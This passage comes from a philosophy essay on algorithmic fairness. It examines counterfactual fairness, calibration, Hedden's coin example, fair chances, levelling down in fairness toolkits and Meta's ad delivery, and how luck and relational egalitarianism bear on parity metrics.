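To test for counterfactual fairness, we change a person's group and whatever group membership influences, such as schooling, and hold everything else fixed. Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) gives the example of a law school that predicts first-year grades from college grades and the LSAT, an entrance test. A white man with a college average of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 150 has a predicted grade of 3.8, above the cutoff of 3.7, so the school admits him. Suppose a model of how race and gender affect results implies that an equally capable and conscientious black woman would have a college average of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 145. Her predicted grade would be 3.5, and the school would reject her. The system is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though it does not use race or gender as an input.

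The perfect predictor can also fail counterfactual fairness. If a Red applicant is unqualified because of her school, and would have gone to a better one had she been Blue, the employer rejects her but would have hired her as a Blue. Counterfactual fairness therefore fits the luck argument better than equalised odds does, because it accounts for disadvantages that arose before the decision.

Castro's version of the definition compares counterparts, who are alike in everything that protected attributes do not influence. The white man and the black woman can be two different people, so we need not suppose that he could have been her. This avoids an apparent conflict with Kripke's argument that nobody could have had different parents.

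#### Spanish at home and Spanish at school

In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan argue that counterfactual fairness is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting egalitarian principles. In one of their cases, an employer needs an intern who is fluent in English and Spanish. Every applicant had to take a language class at school and could have taken Spanish, but only some did. Many Hispanic students speak Spanish at home, so they are fluent whichever class they took. The employer gives all the applicants a Spanish exam.

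Suppose the alternative to Spanish was French, and everyone who took Spanish became fluent.

| Applicant | Result in the exam | Result if only ethnicity were different |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, took Spanish | Pass | Pass |
| Hispanic, took French | Pass | Fail |
| Not Hispanic, took Spanish | Pass | Pass |
| Not Hispanic, took French | Fail | Pass |

The exam is counterfactually unfair to the two applicants who took French. Castro and colleagues still think it can satisfy substantive equality of opportunity, which requires open applications, selection on merit and a sufficient opportunity for everyone to gain the relevant qualifications. Everyone could have learned Spanish, and the job requires it.

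The case is less decisive for luck egalitarians. The two applicants who took French made the same choice, but only the Hispanic one can get the internship, because of the language her parents spoke. The other applicant had worse options, since he had to give up French to qualify and she did not. On Cohen's view that choice comes in degrees, his complaint is weak because he could easily have avoided the disadvantage, but a luck egalitarian need not agree that he has no complaint.

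A second case shows more clearly what counterfactual fairness leaves out. Officials randomly assign students to two high schools, both perfectly integrated by race. One has excellent pre-law courses and the other has none. A law school then admits applicants from these schools who passed a pre-law course. Since race had no effect on which school students attended, the policy is counterfactually fair, but half the students never had a chance to qualify. A luck egalitarian would object just as strongly as if students had been assigned by race.

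Castro and colleagues test counterfactual fairness against luck egalitarianism using the example of a bank that insures businesses against bad decisions. Frank has often been reckless, but the bank's algorithm correctly predicts that he will not be reckless again soon. Rita has always been careful, but the algorithm correctly predicts that she will make an uncharacteristic mistake. The bank insures Frank and rejects Rita. The decisions don't depend on either person's demographic group, so they are counterfactually fair, even though Rita has made better choices so far and gets a worse result.

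They reply in defense of metrics that a measure can be useful in one setting without being right in all of them. We first have to decide which egalitarian principle matters in that setting, and then which measure best tracks it. They add that people can agree on a measure while disagreeing about its moral basis. For example, a luck egalitarian and someone who believes only in rewarding merit could both use counterfactual fairness to check whether an interviewer treats Hispanic and non-Hispanic names alike, but they would disagree about using it to judge the exam.

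### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that a system can violate almost every group metric without treating anyone unfairly because of their group. In his example, each person gets a coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are weighted, and each has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads if the number on the label is above 0.5. No other method is likely to do as well, and this one ignores which room anyone is in.

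In Hedden's example, room A contains 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and eight with coins marked 0.125. Room B contains ten people with coins marked 0.6 and ten with coins marked 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that each kind of coin lands heads at exactly the marked rate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
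| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The predictions violate statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. This happens because most coins in room A are heavily weighted and easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, the predictions satisfy only calibration within groups, since a coin marked 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room.

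If we gave a prize to everyone for whom we predicted heads, eighteen people would miss out because they happened to receive a bad coin, and a luck egalitarian would not think that just. People with bad coins would have the same complaint whether they were in room A or room B, and equalising the number of prizes between the rooms would not resolve it.

#### Whether people are like coins

Hedden acknowledges that real groups differ from the rooms. The people in room A have no history of oppression as a group, and being there does not affect which coin a person holds. Real groups with equal base rates also probably have more similar distributions of risk than the rooms do. Hedden uses the example only to show that a fair system can violate the metrics, and one case is enough to show that.

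Viganò and colleagues replied in 2022 that the example is irrelevant to machine learning, because each label describes that particular coin, whereas a bank judges an applicant by how other people repaid their loans. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers by changing the example slightly. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same weighting, and we label each new coin according to how earlier coins from its batch landed. The predictions seem just as fair, even though we now judge each coin by other coins.

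The claim that calibration is necessary for fairness is harder to defend. Fleisher imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint, which can poison children and is more common in black homeowners' houses. Since treatment costs little compared with the harm it prevents, the city gives every house the highest risk score and treats them all. That score then corresponds to a higher probability of lead for black homeowners than for white ones, so calibration fails, but nobody has reason to complain. Calibration is not sufficient for fairness either. In a case from Benjamin Eva, a bank scores applicants by postcode to exclude black people, most of whom live in poorer areas. If black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, the scores can be calibrated despite the bank's intention.

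Hedden's practical conclusion is easier for luck egalitarians to accept. When a fair predictor contributes to an unjust result, it may be better to leave the predictor alone and correct the injustice elsewhere. For example, charging drivers to enter a city at busy times reduces traffic but burdens poorer commuters more. Hedden suggests keeping the charge and cutting income tax for low earners. Under the same approach, a hospital hires the best surgeon and the state taxes the surgeon's salary.

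### Equal rates and equal chances

The philosopher Sune Holm tried in 2022 to give group metrics a firmer basis in John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", where a person's claim to a good is a reason we owe it to them, such as their need for it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, we can satisfy both equally only by throwing the kidney away. A lottery gives them equal chances, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for equal shares.

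Holm's example is software that helps family doctors decide which patients should see a specialist about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. All patients with the disease have a claim to a referral, and on Holm's account, equal true positive rates give them the same chance of getting one. Other metrics differ in whom they treat as having equal claims. Holm thinks true outcomes, such as having the disease, are a better basis for claims than predictions, which favours equal error rates over predictive parity.

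Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that metrics do not equalise anyone's chances. A true positive rate is a proportion of a group, whose members can have very different chances. Suppose 100 Blue and 100 Red patients have a disease, and the software refers 80 from each group. It fails to refer the other 20 in each group because their clinics use an old camera. If we ran the software again on the same images, it would miss the same 40 people. Every patient's chance of a referral was therefore either zero or 100%, not the 80% that the group figures suggest.

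This is a serious objection to Holm's argument, and it also applies to the luck argument. The 40 patients are worse off because of where their clinics bought a camera, which is a clear case of bad luck, and the equality between Blues and Reds does not help them. Castro and Loi suggest that a defender might instead claim that "statistical individuals", such as the average Red patient with the disease, have equal chances. They admit that much work remains to show why equality between such abstractions should matter.

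#### Mistakes that could easily have gone the other way

Castro later tried to rescue the connection with Broome through counterfactuals. If every event has a prior cause, even the result of a kidney lottery was settled in advance, but the lottery can still be fair as long as nobody lost for the wrong sort of reason. If the winner has friends at the hospital, we can ask whether any of the losers would have won if they had friends there too. On this view, fairness depends on whether the result was influenced by something that gives no one a claim, such as friendship or, usually, race.

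The idea also helps in assessing mistakes. Castro compares two ways of choosing law students, one using each applicant's two best results from three attempts at the LSAT and the other using only how much education the applicant's parents had. Even if both methods are equally accurate, a good student whom the first rejects had unlucky days and could easily have got in, whereas one whom the second rejects could hardly have got in, because her parents' education was settled long before she applied.

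The difference grows when several institutions use similar methods. If three law schools each set their own test, and each wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three will reject her only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all use parents' education instead, all three will reject the same 20% of good applicants. A luck egalitarian who cares about whole lives therefore has a strong reason to prefer the tests, but a metric that compares error rates at a single school can't capture it, because each school's error rate is the same under either method.

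### The same standards for a hiring committee

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, asks whether we would accept the same metrics if people made the decisions. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination kept most of the women from getting the necessary work experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A committee judges men and women by the same standards and correctly classifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

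| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants judged qualified | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 of 320 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| All applicants judged qualified | 194 of 500 (39%) | 66 of 500 (13%) |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

Researchers often look for bias in hiring with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under male and female names. An audit of this committee would find no bias. Yet its judgments are badly calibrated, since a man it considers qualified is three times as likely to be qualified as a woman it considers qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks few people would call this unfair to the men. If the committee improved calibration by giving every man five extra points, we would normally say it had become biased in their favour.

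Defenders of COMPAS argued that its scores are fair because they are calibrated. We can agree with them and still accept the committee's judgments as unbiased only if courts and employers differ in some relevant way, and Lippert-Rasmussen finds no such difference. The use of software is not relevant, because if a computer reached exactly the same verdicts as the committee, no applicant would gain or lose a complaint. Nor does it matter that prison is a harm and a job a benefit, since we would not change our view of the committee if the job turned out to be a bad one. He concludes that calibration is not necessary for fairness when base rates differ, in court or anywhere else. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2024), a later version of the argument, adds that equal error rates may not define fairness either.

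The demand for consistency is reasonable, but ordinary opinion about hiring is less settled than he suggests. Audit studies test whether employers treat similar applicants differently, which the committee does not do. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates across groups, and the committee would fail it because 13% is only about a third of 39%. A luck egalitarian would say that the committee is unbiased but the result is still unjust, because the women did not choose to lack experience. No single metric expresses both judgments, whether it is applied to software or to committees.

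### Metrics as evidence

Several of these critics still accept metrics as evidence. Hedden allows that violating a metric may be some evidence of unfairness, and Lippert-Rasmussen that it may indicate bias. Fleisher develops this idea into a general account, on which a metric provides only evidence of whether a system is fair. Fleisher argues that auditors are therefore mistaken when they treat satisfying a metric as necessary for fairness, as they tend to do, and that developers are mistaken when they treat adjusting a system to satisfy one as sufficient. Similarly, fingerprints on a weapon can help to convict a murderer, even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can leave prints.

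How strong the evidence is depends on what else we know. For an auditor who wants to know whether unchosen disadvantage lies behind an employer's decisions, let H be the hypothesis that it does and E the finding that hiring rates differ widely. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds and thinks such a gap would appear in 80% of cases where H is true and 40% of cases where it is false. Seeing the gap raises the odds of H to two to one, a probability of 67%. But if a vendor has adjusted the system until the hiring rates match, equal rates are certain whether or not H is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Fleisher calls such adjustment "news management" because it changes the evidence without changing what the evidence is about.

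Different metrics can also be evidence for different things, which makes the conflict between them less troubling. Fleisher describes a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan. Such a score should be equally informative for black and white users, so a calibration failure would be concerning. If repayment rates differ, a calibrated score will normally produce unequal false positive rates, but in this case they don't indicate that the score is unfair. Fleisher gives more weight to the unequal false positive rates of COMPAS, because they indicate who bears the burden of needless detention.

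A luck egalitarian can accept this account without finding a metric that expresses the principle. The equal error rates are evidence that the hiring committee judged men and women alike, and the gap between hiring rates of 39% and 13% is evidence that something earlier held the women back. To find out what it was, someone would have to ask how the women lost the chance to gain experience. The remedy might be a training programme, compensation from the firms that turned them away, or a lower bar for experience, and the hiring rates alone give no reason to prefer any of these.

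## Levelling down and the costs of enforcing parity

An employer enforcing statistical parity must still choose the common hiring rate. Suppose 100 Blues and 100 Reds apply, and 60 of the Blues and 40 of the Reds are qualified. The employer could hire 40 from each group. No Red gains from this, because all 40 qualified Reds would already have been hired using the perfect predictor. But 20 qualified Blues miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, and those 20 posts stay empty.

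### Parfit's objection

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. In the 1990s Derek Parfit used it to object to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. It would therefore be better in one way if everyone who can see went blind, since some people are already blind. Many people find this absurd, because the change would benefit nobody.

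Temkin rejects the levelling down objection's assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any way unless it is better for someone. He thinks it would be worse in one way if wicked people ended up happier than good people, even if this were worse for nobody. Most egalitarians reply more simply that equality is one value among several, including people's welfare. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) observe in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that people who care only about equality are rare.

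A luck egalitarian could therefore say that hiring 40 and 40 has something in its favour, if the gap came from bad luck, but that the 20 lost jobs matter more. Even this may concede too much, because luck egalitarians compare persons, and the policy barely reduces inequality between the 200 applicants. Levelling them down to equality would require hiring nobody, and cutting the number hired from 100 to 80 only lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.24.

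Parfit also distinguished telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who think it is wrong only when it comes about in certain ways, such as through cheating or an official's favouritism. Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection. They need not say that it would be better in any way if everyone were blind, because nobody wronged the blind by letting other people see.

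Luck egalitarians also care about how an inequality came about, but they ask whether the worse-off person chose it, not whether anyone wronged that person. They usually hold a telic view limited to unchosen inequalities, meaning they think these inequalities are bad in themselves, including those with natural causes. Parfit's levelling-down objection therefore applies to their view.

### Parity as a duty

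Critics complain that parity can require choosing an algorithm that leaves no group better off and some groups worse off. Sune Holm (2023) recognises this as a form of the levelling-down objection and replies by interpreting parity criteria as deontic. On this interpretation, someone can demand equal error rates because they think a court wrongs defendants if it distributes its errors unequally between groups, without having to think that a world with equal error rates is better.

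This removes the most implausible part of the parity view, but it does not settle what the employer should do. If hiring Blues and Reds at different rates wrongs the Reds, then hiring 40 of each ends the wrong, even though 20 Blues lose their jobs and nobody benefits. A deontic egalitarian who wants to avoid that result has to add that the duty does not apply when equality would help no one, or that a duty to the 20 Blues outweighs it.

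The deontic interpretation is also of limited use to a luck egalitarian, because much of the luck argument's appeal was that it applies even when nobody has behaved badly. The perfect predictor treats qualified people alike, so a deontic egalitarian who objects to the 60 to 40 split has to find a wrong somewhere else, perhaps in how the city funded its schools. The employer may not have committed that wrong, and if nobody did wrong, the gap is not unjust on the deontic view.

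### How programs reach parity

Parity can hold at any common rate, from hiring nobody to hiring everyone. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies parity, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in this way produces levelling down. In the original example, hiring 40 people from each group and hiring 60 from each both lead to 20 mistakes, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the more generous policy.

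When an employer has only estimates, the most accurate rate tends to be in between. Suppose it estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified as follows.

| Estimated chance | Blues | | Estimated chance | Reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | | 90% | 30 |
| 60% | 20 | | 45% | 20 |
| 10% | 30 | | 8% | 50 |

With no parity rule, the employer makes the fewest mistakes by hiring everyone above 50%, which means 70 Blues and 30 Reds. Parity adds mistakes, and how many depends on the hiring rate the two groups share.

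| Hired from each colour | Who gains or loses | Extra mistakes expected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 Blues lose jobs | 20 |
| 50 | 20 Blues lose jobs and 20 Reds gain them | 6 |
| 70 | 40 Reds gain jobs | 19 |

Hiring 50 of each is the most accurate option because it changes only the decisions the employer was least sure about. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that lowering one group's rate while raising the other's is most accurate when the scores are well calibrated. But unless the employer has only 100 jobs, it could have hired the 20 Reds without turning away any Blues.

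To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they predicted which people in a standard dataset earn more than $50,000, and enforced equality in selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates, one at a time. Each time, the rate being equalised rose for the group that had been doing worse and fell for the other. AI Fairness 360 gave the same result on German credit data.

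This isn't quite levelling down in Parfit's sense, because one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term for any loss to the better-off group that was not needed to help the other. To test whether the men's losses in the income data were needed, they raised women's selection rate to the level that ordinary parity methods produce and left men's rate unchanged. The resulting model was more accurate than the one that enforced parity, so the men's losses had not helped the women. Raising women's rate to match men's also produced parity, but with a greater loss of accuracy. These results come from the data used to fit the model and did not affect anyone's income.

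Levelling down in Parfit's sense also occurs. Mittelstadt and colleagues report a study of image recognition by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Developers can easily miss this because fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, not each group's rate.

#### Later measurements

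Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods with four kinds of model on tabular data, such as credit and court records. They made 256 comparisons involving a single protected attribute.

| Selection rate | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Disadvantaged group | 64% | 33% | 3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods are zero-sum rather than levelling down, since one group gains at the other's expense. Their disagreement with Mittelstadt and colleagues is mostly about terminology, because the toolkits produced the same pattern. A further experiment suggests that many of the losses were avoidable. When Chen and colleagues applied the leading method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group benefited, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same. The total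 selection rate was only one percentage point higher, on average, than when they applied the method to everyone. A bank that can make one more loan per hundred applicants could use this approach, but a college with a fixed number of places could not.

Evidence from a working system is less encouraging. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to make the audience for each housing advertisement resemble the pool of eligible users in race and gender. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and had Meta's correction applied to one of each pair. The correction met the settlement's standard. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the mismatch was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8%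 fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached.

The researchers also checked which groups saw less of one advertisement, for a hair product that Meta's system tends to show to Black women. In four of six comparisons by race or gender, both groups saw it less under Meta's correction. This is levelling down in Parfit's sense, although six comparisons are few, and the paired advertisements faced different competition because they went to separate audiences. Imana and colleagues then tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did. The settlement would not have required Meta to check for this difference, because it measures how often users see an advertisement, not how many people see it. Under that measure, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect gender balance.

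Levelling down can sometimes help people indirectly. When a lawsuit sought to stop officials in Benton County, Oregon, from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, the officials stopped issuing licences to anyone until the courts had settled the matter. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise make a model worse for a company's main customers to force the company to improve it for everyone. They doubt that this motive explains much levelling down, since most developers do not know they are levelling down.

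### Maximin, priority and a sufficient minimum

People who want to help Reds without pointlessly harming Blues can replace equality with another aim. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) sets out the options in a framework. Like Loi and colleagues' fair equality of chances, the framework specifies a benefit or harm (U), the groups to compare (A) and what gives people different claims (J). It also requires someone to choose the pattern the distribution should follow, which is what matters for levelling down.

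Let E(U | A = a) be the average utility of group a under a given decision rule, leaving out J for simplicity.

- Strict equality: E(U | A = a) = E(U | A = b) for any two groups.
- Maximin: choose the rule that makes the lowest group average as high as possible.
- Priority: choose the rule that maximises k × E(U | worse-off group) + E(U | better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficiency: E(U | A = a) ≥ t for every group, where t is the minimum that counts as enough.

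The standard metrics are all special cases of strict equality. They differ in how they measure the benefit people receive (U) and what they treat as giving people a claim to it (J). Statistical parity, for example, assumes that all applicants have the same claim to a job and that the job is worth the same to everyone.

The patterns imply different policies when a favourable decision can harm the person who receives it. Suppose a qualified person who gets the job gains 1 and a rejected person gets 0. An unqualified person who gets the job loses 0.5, because they give up other work and the employer soon dismisses them. The table compares three policies, with k = 2.

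| Hired | Blue average | Red average | Lower average | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Blues, 40 Reds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 40 Blues, 40 Reds | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 50 Blues, 50 Reds | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

Strict equality is satisfied only if the employer accepts 40 people from each group, which means turning away 20 qualified Blues for nobody's benefit. Priority favours the perfect predictor. Maximin gives no reason for or against levelling down, because the lower group average is 0.40 under both of the first two policies. Its supporters can break the tie by considering the better-off group next, which favours the perfect predictor. Sufficiency allows both policies if the threshold t is 0.40.

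If an unqualified person gained as much from the job as anyone else, hiring 50 people from each group would give both groups an average of 0.50. Maximin and priority would then favour this policy over the other two. Someone can therefore support equal hiring rates without valuing equality for its own sake, as long as jobs are limited and benefit whoever gets them.

Abandoning strict equality does not always prevent levelling down. Hertweck and colleagues warn that some alternatives still require parity between groups. Suppose 80% of Blues and 60% of Reds have enough to live on, and a rule requires the two shares to be equal. The government could satisfy the rule by making another fifth of Blues destitute. Baumann and colleagues suggest combining equality with a floor, so that no group falls below what it would have had without a fairness rule.

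Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar protection, which they call a minimum rate constraint. For example, a hospital might require a screening program to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. Missing more cancers in one group would never help the hospital meet that target. Scarcity limits this approach. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises the question of why, if not being selected harms people, everyone shouldn't be selected. An employer with 100 jobs cannot select everyone, so it has to decide which group's selection rate may fall. The paper distinguishes losses like these, which someone must bear because of scarcity, from the avoidable losses that a fairness method adds.

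#### Which pattern a luck egalitarian can accept

None of the four patterns, as stated, depends on why one group is worse off. If Reds are less often qualified because they freely turned down a training course, maximin and priority still favour them. A luck egalitarian can correct this by using J to compare only people who made equally responsible choices. Heidari and colleagues did something similar when they raised the worst-off group's average utility across effort ranks.

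With that correction, priority is probably the best fit. It gives extra weight to people who are badly off through bad luck, and on this view a loss that helps nobody is never an improvement. Arneson later moved from equal opportunity for welfare to a similar view, in which a person's claim to help also depends on how responsible they are for needing it. Priority is arguably not egalitarian, since it values benefits to the worse-off rather than equality itself. A luck egalitarian who finds that unsatisfactory can keep equality as one value among several and accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect.

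Sufficiency is a useful addition for luck egalitarians who want to guarantee everyone a decent minimum, including people who chose badly. It can't replace the luck principle, because it permits any amount of bad luck among people who have enough. All these patterns are applied here to group averages, so they could give someone born rich in the Red group priority over someone born poor in the Blue group.

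### Separate cut-offs and lotteries

When an employer with a fixed number of jobs enforces parity, some applicants miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, and the method of enforcement determines which ones. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2023) examines a method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. It leaves applicants' scores unchanged but sets a separate cut-off for each group. To hire the same share of each group, an employer might accept Blues who score above 70 and Reds who score above 60.

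Separate cut-offs are often not enough for equalised odds, because two rates have to match at once. When they are not, the method adds a lottery. For one group, the cut-off might be 60 with probability p and 70 with probability 1 − p. Anyone above 70 gets a favourable decision and anyone below 60 does not, but a person with 65 points gets one only with probability p.

The lottery can be very costly when predictions are better for one group. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of Blues who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not, while the figures for Reds are 70% and 30%. If nobody can improve the test for Reds, a hospital can still achieve equalised odds by ignoring the results of half the Blues, chosen at random, and tossing a coin for them instead:

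true positive rate = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

false positive rate = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

For every 100 Blues with the disease, 20 more now go undiagnosed, and no Red is healthier. Weerts and colleagues think the levelling-down objection succeeds in cases like this. They are more sympathetic to the method when places are limited, because an interview that a Blue loses can go to a Red held back by past injustice.

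Weerts and colleagues also consider whether separate cut-offs hold people to different standards. If a biased test takes about six points off every Red's score, lowering the cut-off for Reds by six points makes the standard equal. This works only if the bias affects all Reds in roughly the same way. If a disease causes fewer symptoms in one group, a lower cut-off cannot show which of its members are ill. They add that developers usually do not model the bias, and instead pick the cut-offs that give the most accurate predictions under parity.

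Lotteries raise further problems. People accept them when a procedure must be impartial, as in a military draft, or when nobody can tell which choice is better. A lottery that applies only to Blues is not impartial. It is easier to defend for borderline cases, but a score near the cut-off may be a poor measure of how uncertain the case is, and the method sets no limit on how many people count as borderline. Two identical applicants can also get different results, and neither can ask for a reason.

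With either method, the burden falls on the people closest to the cut-off. Raising the Blue cut-off from 60 to 70 takes the job from a Blue who scored 65 and may have had few advantages, but it doesn't affect a Blue whose expensive education produced a score of 95. A luck egalitarian who wants to undo the effects of privilege has reason to object that the burden falls on the wrong people.

### Whether the principle condemns its own remedy

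A qualified Blue who loses a job because the cut-off for Blues went up is worse off because of her colour, which she did not choose. If she loses it in a lottery, that is also bad luck. An employer could reply that she gambled by applying, but Reds did not have to take the same gamble, and she could avoid it only by not applying. By the first step of the argument for parity, her loss seems unjust for the same reason as the inequality the remedy was meant to correct.

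Luck egalitarians can answer, as they answered Hurley, that they object to the differences luck makes between people, not to luck itself. If the Blue applicant did well only because she went to a better school, she owed the job partly to good luck, and losing it may leave her no worse off than she would have been with equal chances. When there are more good applicants than jobs, somebody must miss out. Before the change, it was a Red applicant who had done just as much with worse opportunities and had at least as strong a complaint.

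The right answer depends on the applicant. Suppose Nora and Felix are both Blue and score 76. Felix's parents paid for an internship that added ten points. Nora had no internship and would have scored 86 with one. To reach parity, the employer raises the cut-off for Blues from 75 to 80 and rejects them both. Felix would have scored 66 without his parents' money, so he loses a place that he owed to luck. Nora would have qualified under the old cut-off without any help, but she loses her place because other Blues had advantages that she did not.

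The second answer justifies rejecting Felix if a less fortunate applicant gets his job, but it does not justify rejecting Nora. If the employer leaves both posts empty, it justifies neither rejection. Taking ten points off Felix's score would correct for his advantage without excluding Nora, but an employer who knows only their colour cannot do that. A luck egalitarian might still accept the higher cut-off if most of the Blues it excludes are like Felix, but Nora would then have a claim to compensation under the same principle that led to her rejection.

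## Equal standing as a different ground for parity

Nora lost her job under a rule about colour. Luck egalitarians have trouble defending such a rule because their principle compares individuals. Relational egalitarians hold that equality is mainly about people standing as equals rather than having equal shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their aim as communities without social hierarchies, exploitation or marginalisation. If a gap in hiring helps make Reds a lower class of people, a relational egalitarian can object to it whether or not anyone chose to be Red.

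### Anderson's alternative to compensating bad luck

Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is the best-known statement of this view, and it also accuses luck egalitarians of harshness. She argues that egalitarian movements have historically fought the ranking of people by birth or identity, which let those of higher rank exclude, command and despise those below them. On her account, justice aims to end oppression, which people impose on one another. The natural distribution of talents and disabilities is neither just nor unjust, but the way people respond to it can be unjust, as when a city constructs public buildings that wheelchair users cannot enter.

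Anderson uses Sen's idea of capabilities to say what people owe one another. In her view, everyone is entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to take part in society, including the economy, as an equal citizen. She counts businesses as part of civil society, along with shops, buses and schools, because businesses draw their employees from the general public. If such institutions shut out a group or discriminate against it, its members are second-class citizens even if they can vote.

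She allows that a pattern of distribution can be a means to equal relations, a consequence of them, or part of them. Equal voting rights are part of political equality, while the distribution of jobs is more often a means to equal relations. If Reds seldom get jobs with authority, Blues mostly give orders and Reds mostly take them, and both may come to think this natural. A relational egalitarian then has a reason to want more Reds in those jobs that does not depend on whether being Red is a matter of luck.

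Anderson also objects to the attitude behind luck egalitarian compensation. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends money to untalented people with a letter saying that their talents are "too meager to command much market value". She argues that keeping the reason secret would not help, because the recipients would still be getting the money because they were considered inferior. This is a fair criticism of an employer who adds points to every Red's score on the assumption that Reds are less able. It has less force against the ten points for Rosa's missed internship, which correct for something she was denied and imply nothing about her worth.

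### Converts, green eyes and stigma

The woman who converted to Islam at thirty was a problem for luck egalitarians because she could have foreseen that some employers would avoid her. On Anderson's view, people keep their equal standing even when they choose imprudently. Only a crime can justify taking it away, and even criminals keep their claim to food, shelter and medical care. Anderson also includes the freedom to practise one's own culture among the conditions of equality. Employers who avoid Muslims therefore wrong the convert and her Muslim-born neighbour in the same way, and nobody has to investigate how either came to believe.

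The same view explains why eye colour is neglected. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) cites Anderson's later definition of a social hierarchy as a durable inequality between groups, sustained by laws, norms and habits. Someone who rejects an applicant for having green eyes treats that applicant badly but creates no hierarchy, because hardly anyone else ranks people by eye colour.

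This resembles the explanation from social salience, but it also identifies which group has the complaint. Suppose Blues generally rank above Reds, but one profession reverses the usual pattern by hiring 60% of Red applicants and 40% of Blue ones. Statistical parity fails by the same margin as in the original example, yet the gap does not lower Blues' standing. (If the job were domestic service, a high hiring rate for Reds might itself be a sign of their lower rank.) The argument from standing therefore supports a one-sided test better than the usual metrics, which treat gaps in both directions alike.

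Stigma can also persist when rates are equal. Suppose an employer hires 50 Blues and 50 Reds at the same salary, but the Blues assume that their Red colleagues are less competent and leave them out of meetings. Statistical parity holds, and Reds are still inferiors at work. Kong reports that Anderson separates three forms of hierarchy:

- Esteem: public stereotypes mark a group as deserving contempt.
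- Standing: institutions give a group's interests less weight than other people's.
- Domination: members of a group are subject to the arbitrary power of people who do not have to answer to them.

An acceptance rate can reveal some effects of the second, but it is a poor guide to the first and third.

### Bad luck without hierarchy

Bad luck does not always create a hierarchy. Suppose the schools in two valleys all prepare children well enough for decent work and public life, but one valley's schools are superb, and its children get twice as many places at the best university. Nobody looks down on people from the other valley. A luck egalitarian objects to the gap because the children did not choose where to grow up. Anderson has little reason to object, because she guarantees people only enough of each capability to stand as equals. She also holds that deaf people are entitled to equal access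 to civil society, but not to compensation for missing the pleasures of hearing. She says deaf people do not ask for such compensation, but a child with a painful disease that attracts no stigma might well ask for more than medical care.

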